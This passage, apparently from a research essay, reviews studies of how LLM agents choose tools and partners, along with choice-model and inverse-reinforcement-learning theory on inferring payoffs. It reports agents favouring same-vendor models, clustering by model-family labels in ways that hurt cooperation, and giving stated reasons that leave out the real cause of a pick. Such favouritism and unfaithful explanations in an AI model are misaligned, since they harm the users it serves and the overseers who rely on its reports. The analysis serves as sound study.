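| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

All seven models are old by late-2026 standards. None came close to an even split, and all but GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA tended to favour the same tools.

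Rotating the tools' positions in the list separates the effect of a tool from the effect of its position, but it does not reveal what the tool is worth to the agent. DeepSeek has the lowest provider score and the highest position score. Its payoffs may differ little between tools, or they may differ a good deal but rarely affect its choices because it picks from the top of the list so often. An agent that always picked the top entry would have a provider score of zero whatever its payoffs were.

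### Rewritten descriptions and extra training

The researchers also edited the tools' descriptions without changing the tools. When they replaced the description of each group's most popular tool with random text, about 42 per cent of Gemini's picks moved on average. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved about 34 per cent. The swap's effect varied a lot between groups. In one, the two tools traded places, and in another almost nothing changed.

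This rules out an agent that knows how well each service works and chooses by that alone, because the services stayed the same. At least two other combinations of selection rule and payoffs still fit. A model that wants a good forecast and treats the description as evidence of quality would follow the description when it moves, and so would a model that only matches wording. But the match in wording cannot fully explain the choices, because even together with six other features, such as the length of the description and the number of parameters, it explained less than 40 per cent of the variation in how often any model picked the tools.

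To test whether exposure alone can make a model favour a tool, the researchers further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification tool. The tool's share of picks rose from 0.6 per cent to 12.8 per cent, and almost all the rise came in the first third of this training.

Under the softmax rule with β = 1, adding about 3.2 to the tool's payoff and leaving the other four unchanged would produce the same rise. In that case, the training would have made the model value this tool more. But the training text consisted of documents such as how-to guides and release notes, so the model may instead have learned that the tool exists and works, with no change in what it is trying to get. Or the training may just have made the tool's name easier to produce. The training clearly changed the agent, but the picks do not show whether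 it changed the payoffs or the rule.

### Is an even split the right ideal?

Both scores measure distance from an even split, which Blankenstein and colleagues treat as perfectly unbiased choice. This assumes the five tools are worth the same to the agent. All five can answer the request, but they may differ in speed, reliability or anything else an agent might value.

Equal payoffs produce an even split only if the rule also spreads its picks. Suppose all five tools have a payoff of 1. The softmax rule picks each tool 20 per cent of the time, and both scores are zero. A rule that picks the highest payoff and breaks ties by taking the top entry has a position score of 0.8. Both agents gain 1 on every run, so the second agent's bias does not reduce its payoff.

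An even split is still a sensible target for a marketplace that wants to treat its sellers fairly. Blankenstein and colleagues got much closer to it by having a smaller model list the tools that could do the job and then drawing one at random. This cut the average of the two scores from 0.38 to 0.09. The method doesn't require knowing the agent's payoffs, because the random draw replaces the agent's own rule. But it also discards whatever the agent knew about which tool was better.

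Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, start from the opposite assumption, that one tool is clearly worse. They planted flawed tools among good ones and inferred a particular weakness in reasoning from each wrong pick. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called a planted converter advertised as "research-grade" instead of the ordinary one. They concluded that the model prefers tools that sound powerful without checking whether the task needs that power. But an agent that values precision highly and always picks the option with the highest payoff would make the same choice. Inferring a weakness in reasoning is safer with another of their planted tools, which requires a key that the agent does not have, because it is hard to see what an agent could gain from a call that fails.

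### Tool choice in newer models

Position still strongly affects which tools more recent models choose. For *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), Li, Qiao and Gao tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus in August and September 2026. The tools in each comparison differed in only one respect, such as the name or the parameters, and the researchers balanced their positions. When two order-placing tools differed only in name, all five models picked the top one in 92 to 100 per cent of trials. In some comparisons, position alone determined Qwen's picks, and Li and colleagues describe the effects of the tools' features there as "not identified".

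However, none of the five models always picks the first tool listed. When a request asked for a copy of an email to go to a second person, and only one of the two tools had a field for this, every model picked that tool even when it was listed second.

These results fit an agent that values both tools equally whenever both can do the job and breaks ties by position. They also fit an agent that goes down the list and takes the first tool that is good enough. This second agent might value the second tool more and still almost never choose it. A developer who wanted the agent to get what it values could ignore the order of the list if the first explanation were right, but not if the second were.

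Li and colleagues also narrowed down why renaming a parameter can change which tool a model picks. Renaming an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of picks to between 1 and 10 per cent, against 50 per cent for an even split. Renaming it "receiver" left the share at 35 to 51 per cent. The word "receiver" never appeared in the requests, so the models were not just matching words from them. The researchers suggest that "recipient_id" makes the tool look as if it needs an ID number instead of an email address, and the drop disappeared when both tools carried the same explanation of the field. This seems to be good evidence that the models' expectations about a call affect their picks, though the researchers note that they measured behaviour and not the process behind it.

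### Delegation to models from the same vendor

Choices of partners, unlike most choices of tools, raise the question of whether agents favour their own kind. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 11 models from seven vendors hand parts of their work to one another. The 23,375 task runs covered general research questions, customer-service dialogues and function-calling problems. On each task, the agent in charge could call any of the other ten models by name. In one of the five versions of the experiment it saw only their names, and in the other four it could also read profiles of their strengths and weaknesses.

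Each model in the table below chose among ten peers, exactly one of which came from its own vendor, so an agent choosing at random would pick that peer 10 per cent of the time. The last column converts the reported ratios back into counts.

| Agent in charge | Delegations | Same-vendor share, as a multiple of chance | Delegations to the sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52 | 3.65 | about 19 |
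| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27 | 1.85 | about 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 594 | 1.53 | about 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 594 | 1.48 | about 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not reported | 0.70 | – |

Gao and colleagues describe Anthropic's two models as neutral. The other three models had no sibling to favour.

An agent that delegated at random would send 5 or more of 27 delegations to its sibling about 13 per cent of the time, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 5 of 27 could easily be luck. GPT-5.5's 19 of 52 could not easily be luck if the delegations were independent. But an agent can delegate up to ten times in one task, and repeated calls within a task probably tend to go to the same model, in which case they would not be independent.

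Assuming that GPT-5.5's pattern is real, at least three decompositions fit it:

- *Loyalty.* GPT-5.5 gains more when a model from its own vendor does the work. If the other nine peers are worth the same to it, the softmax rule with β = 1 gives GPT-5.4 its 19 picks when GPT-5.4's payoff is about 1.6 higher than theirs.
- *Confidence.* GPT-5.5 gains only from getting the task done, and it expects GPT-5.4 to do it well. The payoffs contain nothing about vendors, and the belief is part of the selection rule.
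- *Familiarity.* GPT-5.5 tends to produce the name that comes most readily, perhaps because names like its own were common in its training. Its picks then say nothing about what it gains.

GPT-5.5's "own kind" consisted of a single model, GPT-5.4, so any advantage specific to GPT-5.4 would explain the pattern equally well. For example, the agents were told that cost matters, and GPT-5.4 was much cheaper to run in this experiment than Anthropic's models.

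The chance rate also has the same weakness as the even split in the tool study, because it assumes all ten peers are equally attractive. But agents from other vendors sent Anthropic and Google models more than their share of work. If Google's models are generally popular, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.70 understates how far it avoided its sibling. Anthropic's "neutral" models may have picked each other less often than other vendors' agents picked them. A fairer baseline for GPT-5.5 would be how often other vendors' agents picked GPT-5.4.

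One result gives some support to the confidence reading. Gao and colleagues identified the peer with the best record on the kind of work at hand. Agents that saw only names picked that peer in 14.2 per cent of delegations, while agents that could look up profiles on demand picked it in 29.5 per cent. Information about competence therefore seems to affect the picks, though this result concerns delegation in general, not any tendency of agents to favour their own vendor.

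### Kinship, labels and reputation

Swapping the models' names is a more direct test. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using two games in which 9 to 25 agents had to elect a leader or vote members out. The agents came from up to five families of open-weight models. Each round, they decided whom to vote for and whom to message.

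When the agents could see which model family each agent belonged to, their agreement clustered by family. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that a Qwen model might carry another family's name, the clusters followed the false labels. All 24 experiments with true or shuffled labels produced such clusters, and none of the 12 without labels did. The agents were therefore responding to the labels rather than recognizing their own family in some other way.

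The effect also appeared when the labels were colours. A colour has no reputation for competence, so confidence in one's own family cannot explain this result. The agents might simply prefer their own label, or they might use labels as an easy way to settle on a candidate when everyone has to agree. If they were using labels to reach agreement, it worked badly, because visible family labels reduced the success rate from 96 to 81 per cent. GPT-5.5 may also have followed the label, but it was choosing someone to do a job, and reputation could matter much more there.

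A fixed taste for one's own group also fits poorly with the results of another experiment. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports tests of fifteen models in arbitrarily named groups. Favouritism almost disappeared when the agents had watched their group treat everyone equally. When the candidate from their own group had been stingy and the outsider generous, eleven of the fifteen models favoured the outsider. An observer could still explain these results with payoffs that depend on the group's customs and each candidate's record, but the agents could also be copying what they have seen.

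Belief seems to play a larger part when agents choose between commercial providers. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as they searched the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements and rotated the search results, as Blankenstein and colleagues did with tools. Every model favoured some websites over others, and models picked the same item more often when the researchers put a favoured site's name on it.

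The preference for certain sites could outweigh a real difference in quality. In one set of comparisons, one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and the model picked exactly one of the two. In the typical case, it picked the worse item 68 per cent of the time when that item came from a favoured site and the better one came from a disfavoured site, and 2 per cent of the time when the sites were reversed.

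Song and colleagues then supplied details that were missing from the listings, and the preference for favoured sites shrank. This would happen if a model had been using the site's name to guess at the missing details, whereas a pure taste for Booking.com would not explain the change. Belief is therefore the more natural explanation for part of the effect. But a rule that matches wording could also produce it, because a fuller listing shares more words with the request.

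### Partners that differ only in personality

In their July 2026 partner-choice experiment, Wang and colleagues tried to remove competence from the choice by declaring all six candidates equal, including in speed and cost. Five candidates each had one marked trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism), and the sixth was balanced. The researchers randomised the candidates' names and order, and found no sign that position mattered. Hosts and candidates all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not carry over to other models.

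In 150 trials, the host had no personality of its own. It picked the conscientious candidate 103 times, the open one 33 times and the neurotic one 14 times, and never picked the other three. The choice depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Candidates picked most often |
|---|---|
| Creative ideation | Open, 100% |
| Strategic planning | Conscientious, 96.7% |
| Problem solving | Conscientious, 96.7% |
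| Information synthesis | Conscientious, 90.0% |
| Analytical reasoning | Conscientious, 60.0%; neurotic, 36.7% |

One explanation is that the host gains from a good result and expects an organised partner to plan better. The prompt did not rule this out, because it said the candidates differed in "personality and working style", and a suitable working style could help even if capability is equal. Wang and colleagues think the hosts took the descriptions as signs of capability despite what the prompt said.

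Another explanation is that the host matches wording. The open candidate's description mentions "novel, unconventional approaches", and one of the creative tasks asks for "novel product concepts". A rule that pairs similar phrases would pick the open candidate without any expectation about the result. If an orchestrator assigned the agreeable partner to a creative task instead, a host that expected better results from the open candidate would lose something, but a host that only matches phrases might lose nothing.

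In another 225 trials, the host had one of the five marked personalities, and one of the six candidates always shared it. Hosts picked that candidate 25 times, or 11.1 per cent, below the 16.7 per cent expected from random choice. These agents did not show the human tendency to associate with similar others.

The neutral host's picks make this result informative by providing a baseline. If a conscientious host picks a conscientious partner for a planning task, it may be drawn to a similar personality, or it may be making the choice any host would make for that task. A host drawn to similar partners should pick them more often than the neutral host does, while a host that only matches partners to tasks should pick them about as often.

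| Host's personality | Picked its own type | Neutral host picked that type |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 28.9% | 68.7% |
| Open | 24.4% | 22.0% |
| Neurotic | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Extraverted | 0% | 0% |
| Agreeable | 0% | 0% |

The conscientious hosts picked their own type far less often than the neutral host did, which counts against both hypotheses. They mostly picked neurotic or open partners.

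Wang and colleagues offer two interpretations of the low overall rate of self-similar picks. Hosts may seek partners who complement them, or most hosts may have kept picking whatever type the task called for, which would by itself push self-similar picks below chance. The neutral host's picks seem to rule out the second interpretation. Each type of host did 45 trials on the same mix of tasks, so if every host had picked as the neutral host did, the expected number of self-similar picks would have been 45 × (0.687 + 0.220 + 0.093) = 45. That is 20 per cent of the 225 trials, which is above chance. Almost the whole shortfall comes from the conscientious hosts, who picked their own type 13 times, compared with about 31 expected at the neutral host's rate.

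The baseline is useful for choosing between hypotheses specified in advance, but it doesn't identify the rule and the payoffs. A conscientious host may gain more from a partner who supplies what it lacks. Alternatively, it may have the same payoffs as the neutral host, and the personality text may have changed only the rule. For instance, the host's prompt already describes an organised and disciplined agent, so a model that avoids repeating what is in its prompt would choose a candidate described differently.

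The comparison also assumes that the personality text does not change the value of a good match between partner and task. If the text changes what the host wants from a partner, the neutral host is a different agent with different payoffs. The picks cannot show whether the text has had this effect.

### Stated reasons as evidence

In their one-sentence reasons, the hosts wrote that they wanted "original concepts" for creative tasks, and for analytical tasks they praised the neurotic candidate's vigilance. Conscientious hosts typically explained that a vigilant or imaginative partner would add what they did not already provide. These reasons may not supply the missing information about payoffs, even though they appear to.

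Formally, an agent's stated reasons do not help separate its selection rule from its payoffs. An observer can treat each pick and its reason as a single, longer action. There are finitely many sentences of a given length, so the one-line proof from the 2018 theorem still applies. A rule that ignores payoffs can produce both the picks and the reasons.

An agent's stated reasons are more informative if the observer assumes they are roughly honest and accurate. Even then, they usually name a feature of the option without explaining why it matters. An agent might say "This partner is careful" because it values care for its own sake, or because it values a correct answer and thinks care will help. Agents also do not always give a reason that distinguishes the options. A preliminary look by Blankenstein and colleagues at their models' reasoning suggested that the models often did not say why they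 chose that specific tool.

Rotating the order of the options can show that an agent's stated reason leaves out the real cause of its choice. An agent might pick weather service A and cite its detailed forecasts, then pick B when B moves to the top of the list and cite its wide coverage. Both reasons may be true of the services, but the order of the list changed the choice.

Stated reasons are probably most useful as a source of hypotheses to test. In the voting games of Del Giudice and colleagues, the agents mentioned model families in their messages only when they could see the labels. That alone would be weak evidence, but it agrees with the results of shuffling and removing the labels. The neurotic candidate could be tested in a similar way. If hosts pick it for its vigilance, moving the phrase about noticing risks to the agreeable candidate's description should shift some of the picks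 to that candidate.

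## What assuming noisy rationality buys

Most methods for inferring preferences from behaviour assume a selection rule, usually some form of noisy rationality such as the softmax rule, and work backwards from it. With softmax, we can draw definite conclusions about payoffs from the 60, 30 and 10 per cent for T1, T2 and T3, but some of those conclusions depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

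### From frequencies to payoff gaps

Under the softmax rule, an agent picks option i with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(\beta R_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta R_j)}.$$

The sum at the bottom is the same for every option on the menu, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another. Taking the natural logarithm of the ratio gives

$$\ln\frac{P_i}{P_j} = \beta\,(R_i - R_j).$$

For T1 and T2 this is ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, and for T2 and T3 it is ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10. If the rule is right, the payoff rises about 1.6 times as much from T3 to T2 as from T2 to T1. The formula contains only differences between payoffs, so it doesn't determine their zero point, which is harmless.

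Daniel McFadden's survey of choice models, *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), traces this way of inverting observed frequencies to Joseph Berkson in 1944. The method works best when the observer sees the same choice many times. Economists often can't arrange that, but a developer can rerun a prompt as often as the budget allows. With 100 runs, the standard error of the 1.10 estimate is about 0.37, so the true figure could easily be 0.5 or 1.7. With 10,000 runs, it falls to about 0.04.

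However, softmax can reproduce any three frequencies above zero, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the rule. An observer needs more than one menu to test it.

### Precision and the size of the payoffs

The formula contains β and the payoffs only as a product. If we double β and halve every payoff, the agent picks each option with the same probability as before. An agent with strong preferences that it follows loosely therefore looks the same as an agent with weak preferences that it follows closely.

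Researchers often handle this by setting β to 1. In *Note on the scale parameter*, a teaching note on these models, Michel Bierlaire points out that an unidentified parameter still exists, and that this matters when someone applies the model. The earlier example, in which an upgrade raises T2's payoff by 0.5, shows why. With β = 1, T2's share of the picks rises from 30 to about 41 per cent. With β = 10 and original payoffs a tenth as large, the picks before the upgrade are identical, but the same 0.5 increase raises T2's share to about 98 per cent.

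Limits on the payoffs help a little, because they set a minimum for β but no maximum. If payoffs must lie between −1 and 1, as in the 2018 theorem, T1's payoff can exceed T3's by at most 2. The scaled gap between them is 1.79, so β must be at least about 0.9.

Comparisons between tasks have the same problem. Suppose an agent chooses one translator over another in 90 per cent of contract tasks, and one weather service over another in 60 per cent of weather tasks. The scaled gaps are 2.20 and 0.41. The agent may gain more from the right translator than from the right weather service, or it may choose more carefully in contract tasks. To tell which, the observer has to assume that β is the same in both tasks or find out how it differs.

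The calculation also assumes that β is positive, which is easy to overlook because the definition of the rule usually includes it. With β = −1, the same frequencies give the negated pair, in which T3 is the best tool and T1 the worst.

### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce arrived at the formula in 1959 from an assumption about menus, called the Choice Axiom. It requires that if an agent picks T1 twice as often as T2 from a large menu, it also does so when T1 and T2 are the only options. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, restates Luce's main result. The axiom holds exactly when every option has a positive number v such that

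$$P_i = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}.$$

The choices determine these numbers up to a constant factor. For T1, T2 and T3, they could be 6, 3 and 1. Setting v = exp(βR) gives the softmax rule, but the axiom does not require this.

Luce's formula can also be derived from noise. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and that people pick the option with the largest total each time they choose. Thurstone used normally distributed disturbances. Holman and Marley later showed that independent disturbances produce Luce's formula exactly if they follow the double exponential distribution, which is lopsided. Yellott proved that, if the disturbances are independent and all have the same distribution, only the double exponential produces the formula for choices from both pairs and sets of three. Other distributions also work if people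 choose only from pairs.

McFadden brought the approach into economics, in work that includes *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). According to McFadden's survey, a problem in analysing highway route selection prompted that work, which grew partly out of Luce's theory. In Access Magazine, McFadden describes the randomness as a distribution of tastes. Two travellers who face the same fares may choose differently for reasons the researcher can't see.

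This account of the noise fits travellers better than it fits a language model. When a developer runs one prompt twice, the agent and the task are the same, and often only the random numbers the software draws differ. Saying that the agent's tastes vary between runs then means that its payoffs depend on a random number. The same move in the greedy pair made every pick correct by definition.

### Other noise, other gaps

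Suppose that in 15 per cent of runs the agent lapses and picks one of the three tools at random. Each tool then gets 5 percentage points from lapses, which leaves 55, 25 and 5 points from the softmax rule. The scaled gaps become ln(55/25) = 0.79 and ln(25/5) = 1.61. The tools stay in the same order, but the second gap is now about twice the first instead of 1.6 times.

The table compares this rule with two others. Thurstone's rule uses independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The other makes each option's probability proportional to its payoff, and belongs to a family covered in McFadden's survey, in which some increasing function of the payoff replaces the exponential. All four rules produce 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

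| Selection rule | T1 minus T2 | T2 minus T3 | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.6 |
| Softmax with 15% random lapses | 0.79 | 1.61 | 2.0 |
| Highest payoff after adding normal noise | 0.59 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| Probability proportional to payoff | 3 | 2 | 0.7 |

The rows use different units, so only the last column is comparable between them. That column can matter in practice. Suppose a marketplace wants to replace T2 with a reseller that forwards half its calls to T1 and half to T3. The agent's payoff from the reseller is the average of its payoffs from T1 and T3. Under the first three rules, that average is lower than the payoff from T2, so the agent loses. Under the last rule, the payoffs from T1, T2 and T3 are 6, 3 and 1, so the average is 3.5 and the agent gains.

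The frequencies do limit the lapse rate to below 30 per cent, because T3 gets a third of the lapses but only 10 per cent of the picks. But the second gap grows without bound as the rate approaches that limit. At 29 per cent, it is about 4.5 times the first. More runs reduce the sampling error in each row of the table but give no reason to prefer one row to another.

### How much each assumption adds

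We can rank the assumptions by how much they claim about the selection rule, from weakest to strongest.

| What the observer assumes | What the frequencies then reveal |
|---|---|
| The agent picks the best option most often | T1 is best |
| The agent picks options with higher payoffs more often | T1 is better than T2, and T2 is better than T3 |
| The noise has a known form, such as softmax with an unknown positive β | The second gap is 1.6 times the first |
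| The noise has a known form and β is 1 | The gaps are 0.69 and 1.10 |

All four are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because the log can't confirm any of them. An operator who only has to choose which tool to keep needs the first. The case of the marketplace with the reseller requires the third, and predicting the effect of an upgrade of known size requires the fourth.

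An observer who knows what the payoffs depend on can sometimes learn more from a weak assumption. Suppose an agent's payoff from a tool is a weighted sum of its speed and price. McFadden describes Charles Manski's method, which looks for the weights that give the chosen tool the higher score as often as possible. With enough varied choices between two tools, the method gives the weight on speed relative to the weight on price, without a formula for the noise. But the observer must assume that the list of features is right. If the agent also responds to the tool's name, the method may attribute that influence to speed or price.

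### When a pick affects later steps

So far each pick has stood alone, but an agent may also pick a partner because of what the partner makes possible later. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this more general case for the three models of behaviour that researchers use most:

- An *optimal* agent takes only actions with the highest total payoff, counting later steps. It gives less weight to payoffs that arrive later, and the *discount factor* specifies how much less.
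- A *Boltzmann-rational* agent applies the softmax rule to those totals.
- A *maximum-entropy* agent maximises its payoffs plus a bonus for being unpredictable at each step.

For a single pick with no later steps, the last two models are the same rule, with β equal to 1 divided by the weight on the bonus. When there are later steps, they can predict different choices. Suppose an agent first picks a directory and then a weather service from it. Directory A lists three services, each worth 1, and directory B lists one service worth 1.5. With a weight of 1 on the bonus and no discounting, a maximum-entropy agent picks A about 65 per cent of the time, because it earns a bonus for choosing unpredictably among A's three services. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that A offers the better service.

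If an observer knows that one of the last two models is correct, and knows its parameters and how the environment works, two kinds of ambiguity about the payoffs remain. The first is when the agent gains. An agent that consults a planning partner before it calls a tool may gain when the plan arrives or when the tool returns its answer, and suitable payoffs of either kind lead to the same choices. The second is which outcomes the agent gains from. Suppose a tool succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The agent may gain 1 from a success and nothing from a failure, or 0.8 from every call, whatever the result. Its average gain is 0.8 in both cases, so its choices are the same.

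Neither ambiguity changes how courses of action rank in the setting where the observer watched the agent, but both can matter when that setting changes. If the tool becomes 95 per cent reliable, its average payoff rises to 0.95 in the first case and stays at 0.8 in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models can guarantee correct conclusions when the chances of each outcome change.

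The observer learns less about payoffs under the optimal model, since an optimal agent that always picks T1 reveals nothing about how T2 compares with T3. The model also fits the running example badly. An agent that picks only the best tools, yet picks all three, must gain equally from each, so the observer would have to conclude that choice rates of 60, 30 and 10 per cent reveal no preference.

### Which mistakes an inference survives

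Real agents won't match any of these models exactly, so it matters how wrong a model can be before the conclusions fail. Skalse and Abate give necessary and sufficient conditions for the conclusions to hold. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality still identifies the best course of action if the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. An agent with occasional random lapses meets this condition.

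The observer can be wrong about β, but nothing else, and still rank all courses of action correctly, including mixtures such as the reseller's. This agrees with the table of noise models, where lapses preserved the order of the tools but changed the relative size of the gaps. The real β may even vary with the agent's payoffs. But Skalse and Abate define β as positive, so their result does not cover an observer who has the sign wrong.

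If the whole ranking has to be right, the maximum-entropy model is likewise robust only to a wrong weight on its bonus. The optimal model is not robust to any error. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), places the maximum-entropy model between the other two in overall robustness.

All three models are fragile to small errors in the discount factor, because the ambiguity about timing cancels out only at the right value. Suppose the observer assumes 0.90, and the candidate payoffs subtract M from the tool call and add 0.90M to the planning step before it. These changes cancel out at a discount factor of 0.90, but at 0.91 they leave a difference of 0.01M. If M is 1,000 and the real payoffs are around 1, that difference is 10, which swamps them. The models are just as fragile to small errors in the probabilities of what follows each pick. Skalse and Abate's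 scale for errors in payoffs runs from 0, the same ranking of all courses of action, to 1, the opposite ranking. No error in the discount factor or the probabilities is small enough to guarantee a result below 0.5 on this scale.

This is a worst case, and the risk is smaller if the observer has good reason to rule out such lopsided payoffs. An error in the discount factor also does no harm when the agent makes one choice and the task ends. It matters more when an agent runs for hours and chooses partners partly for what they will do later.

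Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the observed frequencies can produce large errors in the inferred payoffs. Two tools with shares of 50.1 and 49.9 per cent swap ranks if the shares shift by 0.2 percentage points. But they note that their proof establishes this sensitivity only where payoffs are nearly equal. The frequencies for T1, T2 and T3 are far enough apart that a small error would not change their order.

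### Agents whose preferences shift over time

The three standard models assume exponential discounting, in which every extra step of delay reduces a payoff by the same proportion. People seem closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, which gives a payoff t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Joining has a payoff of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the results 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they prefer to go home, which is worth 0.

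Such an agent's behavior depends on how it handles the conflict. A *resolute* agent joins and exercises because it sticks to its first plan. A *naïve* agent joins and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it would go home, so it never joins. An observer who watched the naïve agent and assumed exponential discounting would have to conclude that joining has a payoff of at least 0, when it is −1.

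Skalse and Abate build a softmax version of each agent. They prove that, in general, even unlimited data and the correct model leave the payoffs too ambiguous to work out what the agent should do under a different form of discounting. How much this matters for AI agents depends on whether they discount in this way.

### Does softmax suit a language model?

The assumption of noisy rationality seems to suit an AI agent well, because language models choose each token with the softmax formula. Developers can adjust the precision, β, through a setting called the *temperature*, which divides every logit. Suppose the names T1, T2 and T3 are single tokens and the model answers immediately. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the logarithm of every ratio between their probabilities, so 60, 30 and 10 per cent become about 78, 20 and 2. An observer who kept β at 1 would conclude that the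 payoff gaps had doubled, although the developer had changed only the temperature.

Knowing the temperature isn't enough to determine β either, because the observer would still need to know how many logit units correspond to one unit of payoff.

The match with softmax is weaker still when the model reasons before it picks. Suppose that, at a temperature above zero, an agent begins its reasoning with speed in 30 per cent of runs, reliability in 30 per cent and price in 40 per cent. Starting with speed or reliability always leads it to T1, and starting with price always leads it to T2, so it picks T1 in 60 per cent of runs. At a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most likely next token, it always starts with price and picks T2. Changing the temperature presumably doesn't change the agent's payoffs. So unless the tools are equally good, even the modest assumption that the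 agent picks the better option more often must be false at one of the two temperatures.

Habits are a more serious problem because they push picks in a consistent direction. In the experiments described earlier, models often favoured the top of a list. Suppose T1 is always listed first, and the agent takes the first entry out of habit in 40 per cent of runs. The agent's other picks are then T1 in 20 per cent of all runs, T2 in 30 per cent and T3 in 10 per cent, which makes T2 the best tool. The softmax calculation would attribute T1's whole lead to its payoff.

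Rotating the list helps because it spreads the picks that come purely from a position habit evenly over the tools, like the random lapses in the earlier calculation. If the remaining picks follow the payoffs, the tools' payoff ranking can still be recovered, but the relative size of the gaps depends on how the habit works. Suppose an agent picks A over B in 90 per cent of runs when A is on top and in 50 per cent when B is on top. Two explanations fit these rates exactly. In the first, the agent takes the top entry in 40 per cent of runs without weighing anything and favours A by five to one in the rest, so the scaled gap is ln(5) = 1.61. In the second, the top position adds a fixed amount to an option's logit. Averaging the two log ratios, 2.20 and 0, cancels that amount and gives a gap of 1.10.

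Rotation does not remove the effect of habits that follow a tool wherever it appears, such as a preference for descriptions that repeat the words of the request. The softmax calculation counts the effect of the wording as part of the tool's payoff. An observer could model wording as a separate influence, and this may be worthwhile. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred payoffs, and more accurate models reduced them. But to make the correction, the observer must already have decided that the agent gains nothing from the wording itself.

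## What varying the menu adds

An observer can test the softmax rule with two menus on the same task, but not with one. How much the observer then learns about payoffs depends on what stays the same when the menu changes, which the observer must partly assume.

### Why more menus are not enough

On the full menu, the agent picked T2 three times as often as T3. Suppose a developer removes T1, and the agent then picks T2 and T3 equally often. If payoffs may change with the menu, the softmax rule fits both results. With β = 1, T2's payoff exceeds T3's by 1.10 on the full menu, and the two payoffs are equal on the short one. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, call this version of the rule the universal logit and point out that it can express any set of choice frequencies.

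Each new menu of three tools adds two independent frequencies but also two new payoff gaps, so the observer still can't determine both the rule and the payoffs. The same problem arises if the rule may change with the menu, since the agent could follow payoffs closely on the full menu and choose with equal probability on the short one.

Varying the menu helps only if the same payoffs and the same rule apply on every menu, and if the rule responds only to the payoffs of the options on offer. The last condition excludes a rule that ignores payoffs and picks each tool at a frequency listed in a table, because that rule depends on which tools are on the menu. It doesn't exclude a rule that always picks the option with the lowest payoff, so the observer must also assume that a higher payoff makes an option more likely to be picked.

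### Consistent maximisers

If an agent always picks the option with the highest payoff, its picks from pairs reveal its whole ranking. Five weather services make ten pairs, and ten picks put the services in order, barring ties. The observer can also use the picks to test whether the agent follows this rule. No payoffs fit if it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, or if it picks A from the pair A and B but picks B when C is added. With three options, there are 24 possible combinations of picks from the three pairs and the full menu. Only six of them match a ranking, so an agent that picked at random would pass the test one time in four.

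An agent can pass every test of consistency across menus without choosing by payoff. If the software always lists the tools in the same order, an agent that always picks the first one will pass, and the ranking that the observer recovers will be the list order. Rotating the list exposes this habit, but not a habit of choosing tools by matching words in their descriptions to the task.

When tools differ in price and speed, there are infinitely many possible tools, so a finite number of pairs leaves some comparisons untested. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018) show that, without further restrictions, an experimenter who keeps fitting a preference to more and more pairs may conclude that the subject is indifferent between everything, whatever the subject really prefers. They avoid this by restricting preferences in advance, for example by assuming that the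 agent never prefers a tool that is both slower and more expensive. Under some technical conditions, every ranking that fits the choices then approaches the true one as the number of pairs grows. Numerical payoffs are harder to recover, because only carefully selected estimates are sure to converge.

Assuming which direction payoffs run also rules out the reversed reading. If an agent keeps picking fast, cheap tools, the negated payoffs would mean that it gains from slow, expensive ones, which contradicts the assumption. This conclusion depends on the assumption about payoffs, not on observing more menus.

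### What happens when T1 disappears

Language models rarely pick the same option on every run, so an observer usually has to compare how often they pick each one. Under softmax, removing an option from the menu doesn't change the ratio between the frequencies of any two that remain. With T1 on the menu, the ratio of T2 choices to T3 choices was 30 to 10, so without T1 they should split 75/25.

The version with lapses predicts a slightly different split, about 78/22 in favour of T2. The agent still picks at random in 15 per cent of runs, which now gives each tool 7.5 percentage points. In the other 85 per cent it favours T2 by five to one, which adds 70.8 points to T2's share. The table also includes the two other rules from the earlier comparison of noise models, each set to reproduce the 60, 30 and 10 per cent shares on the full menu.

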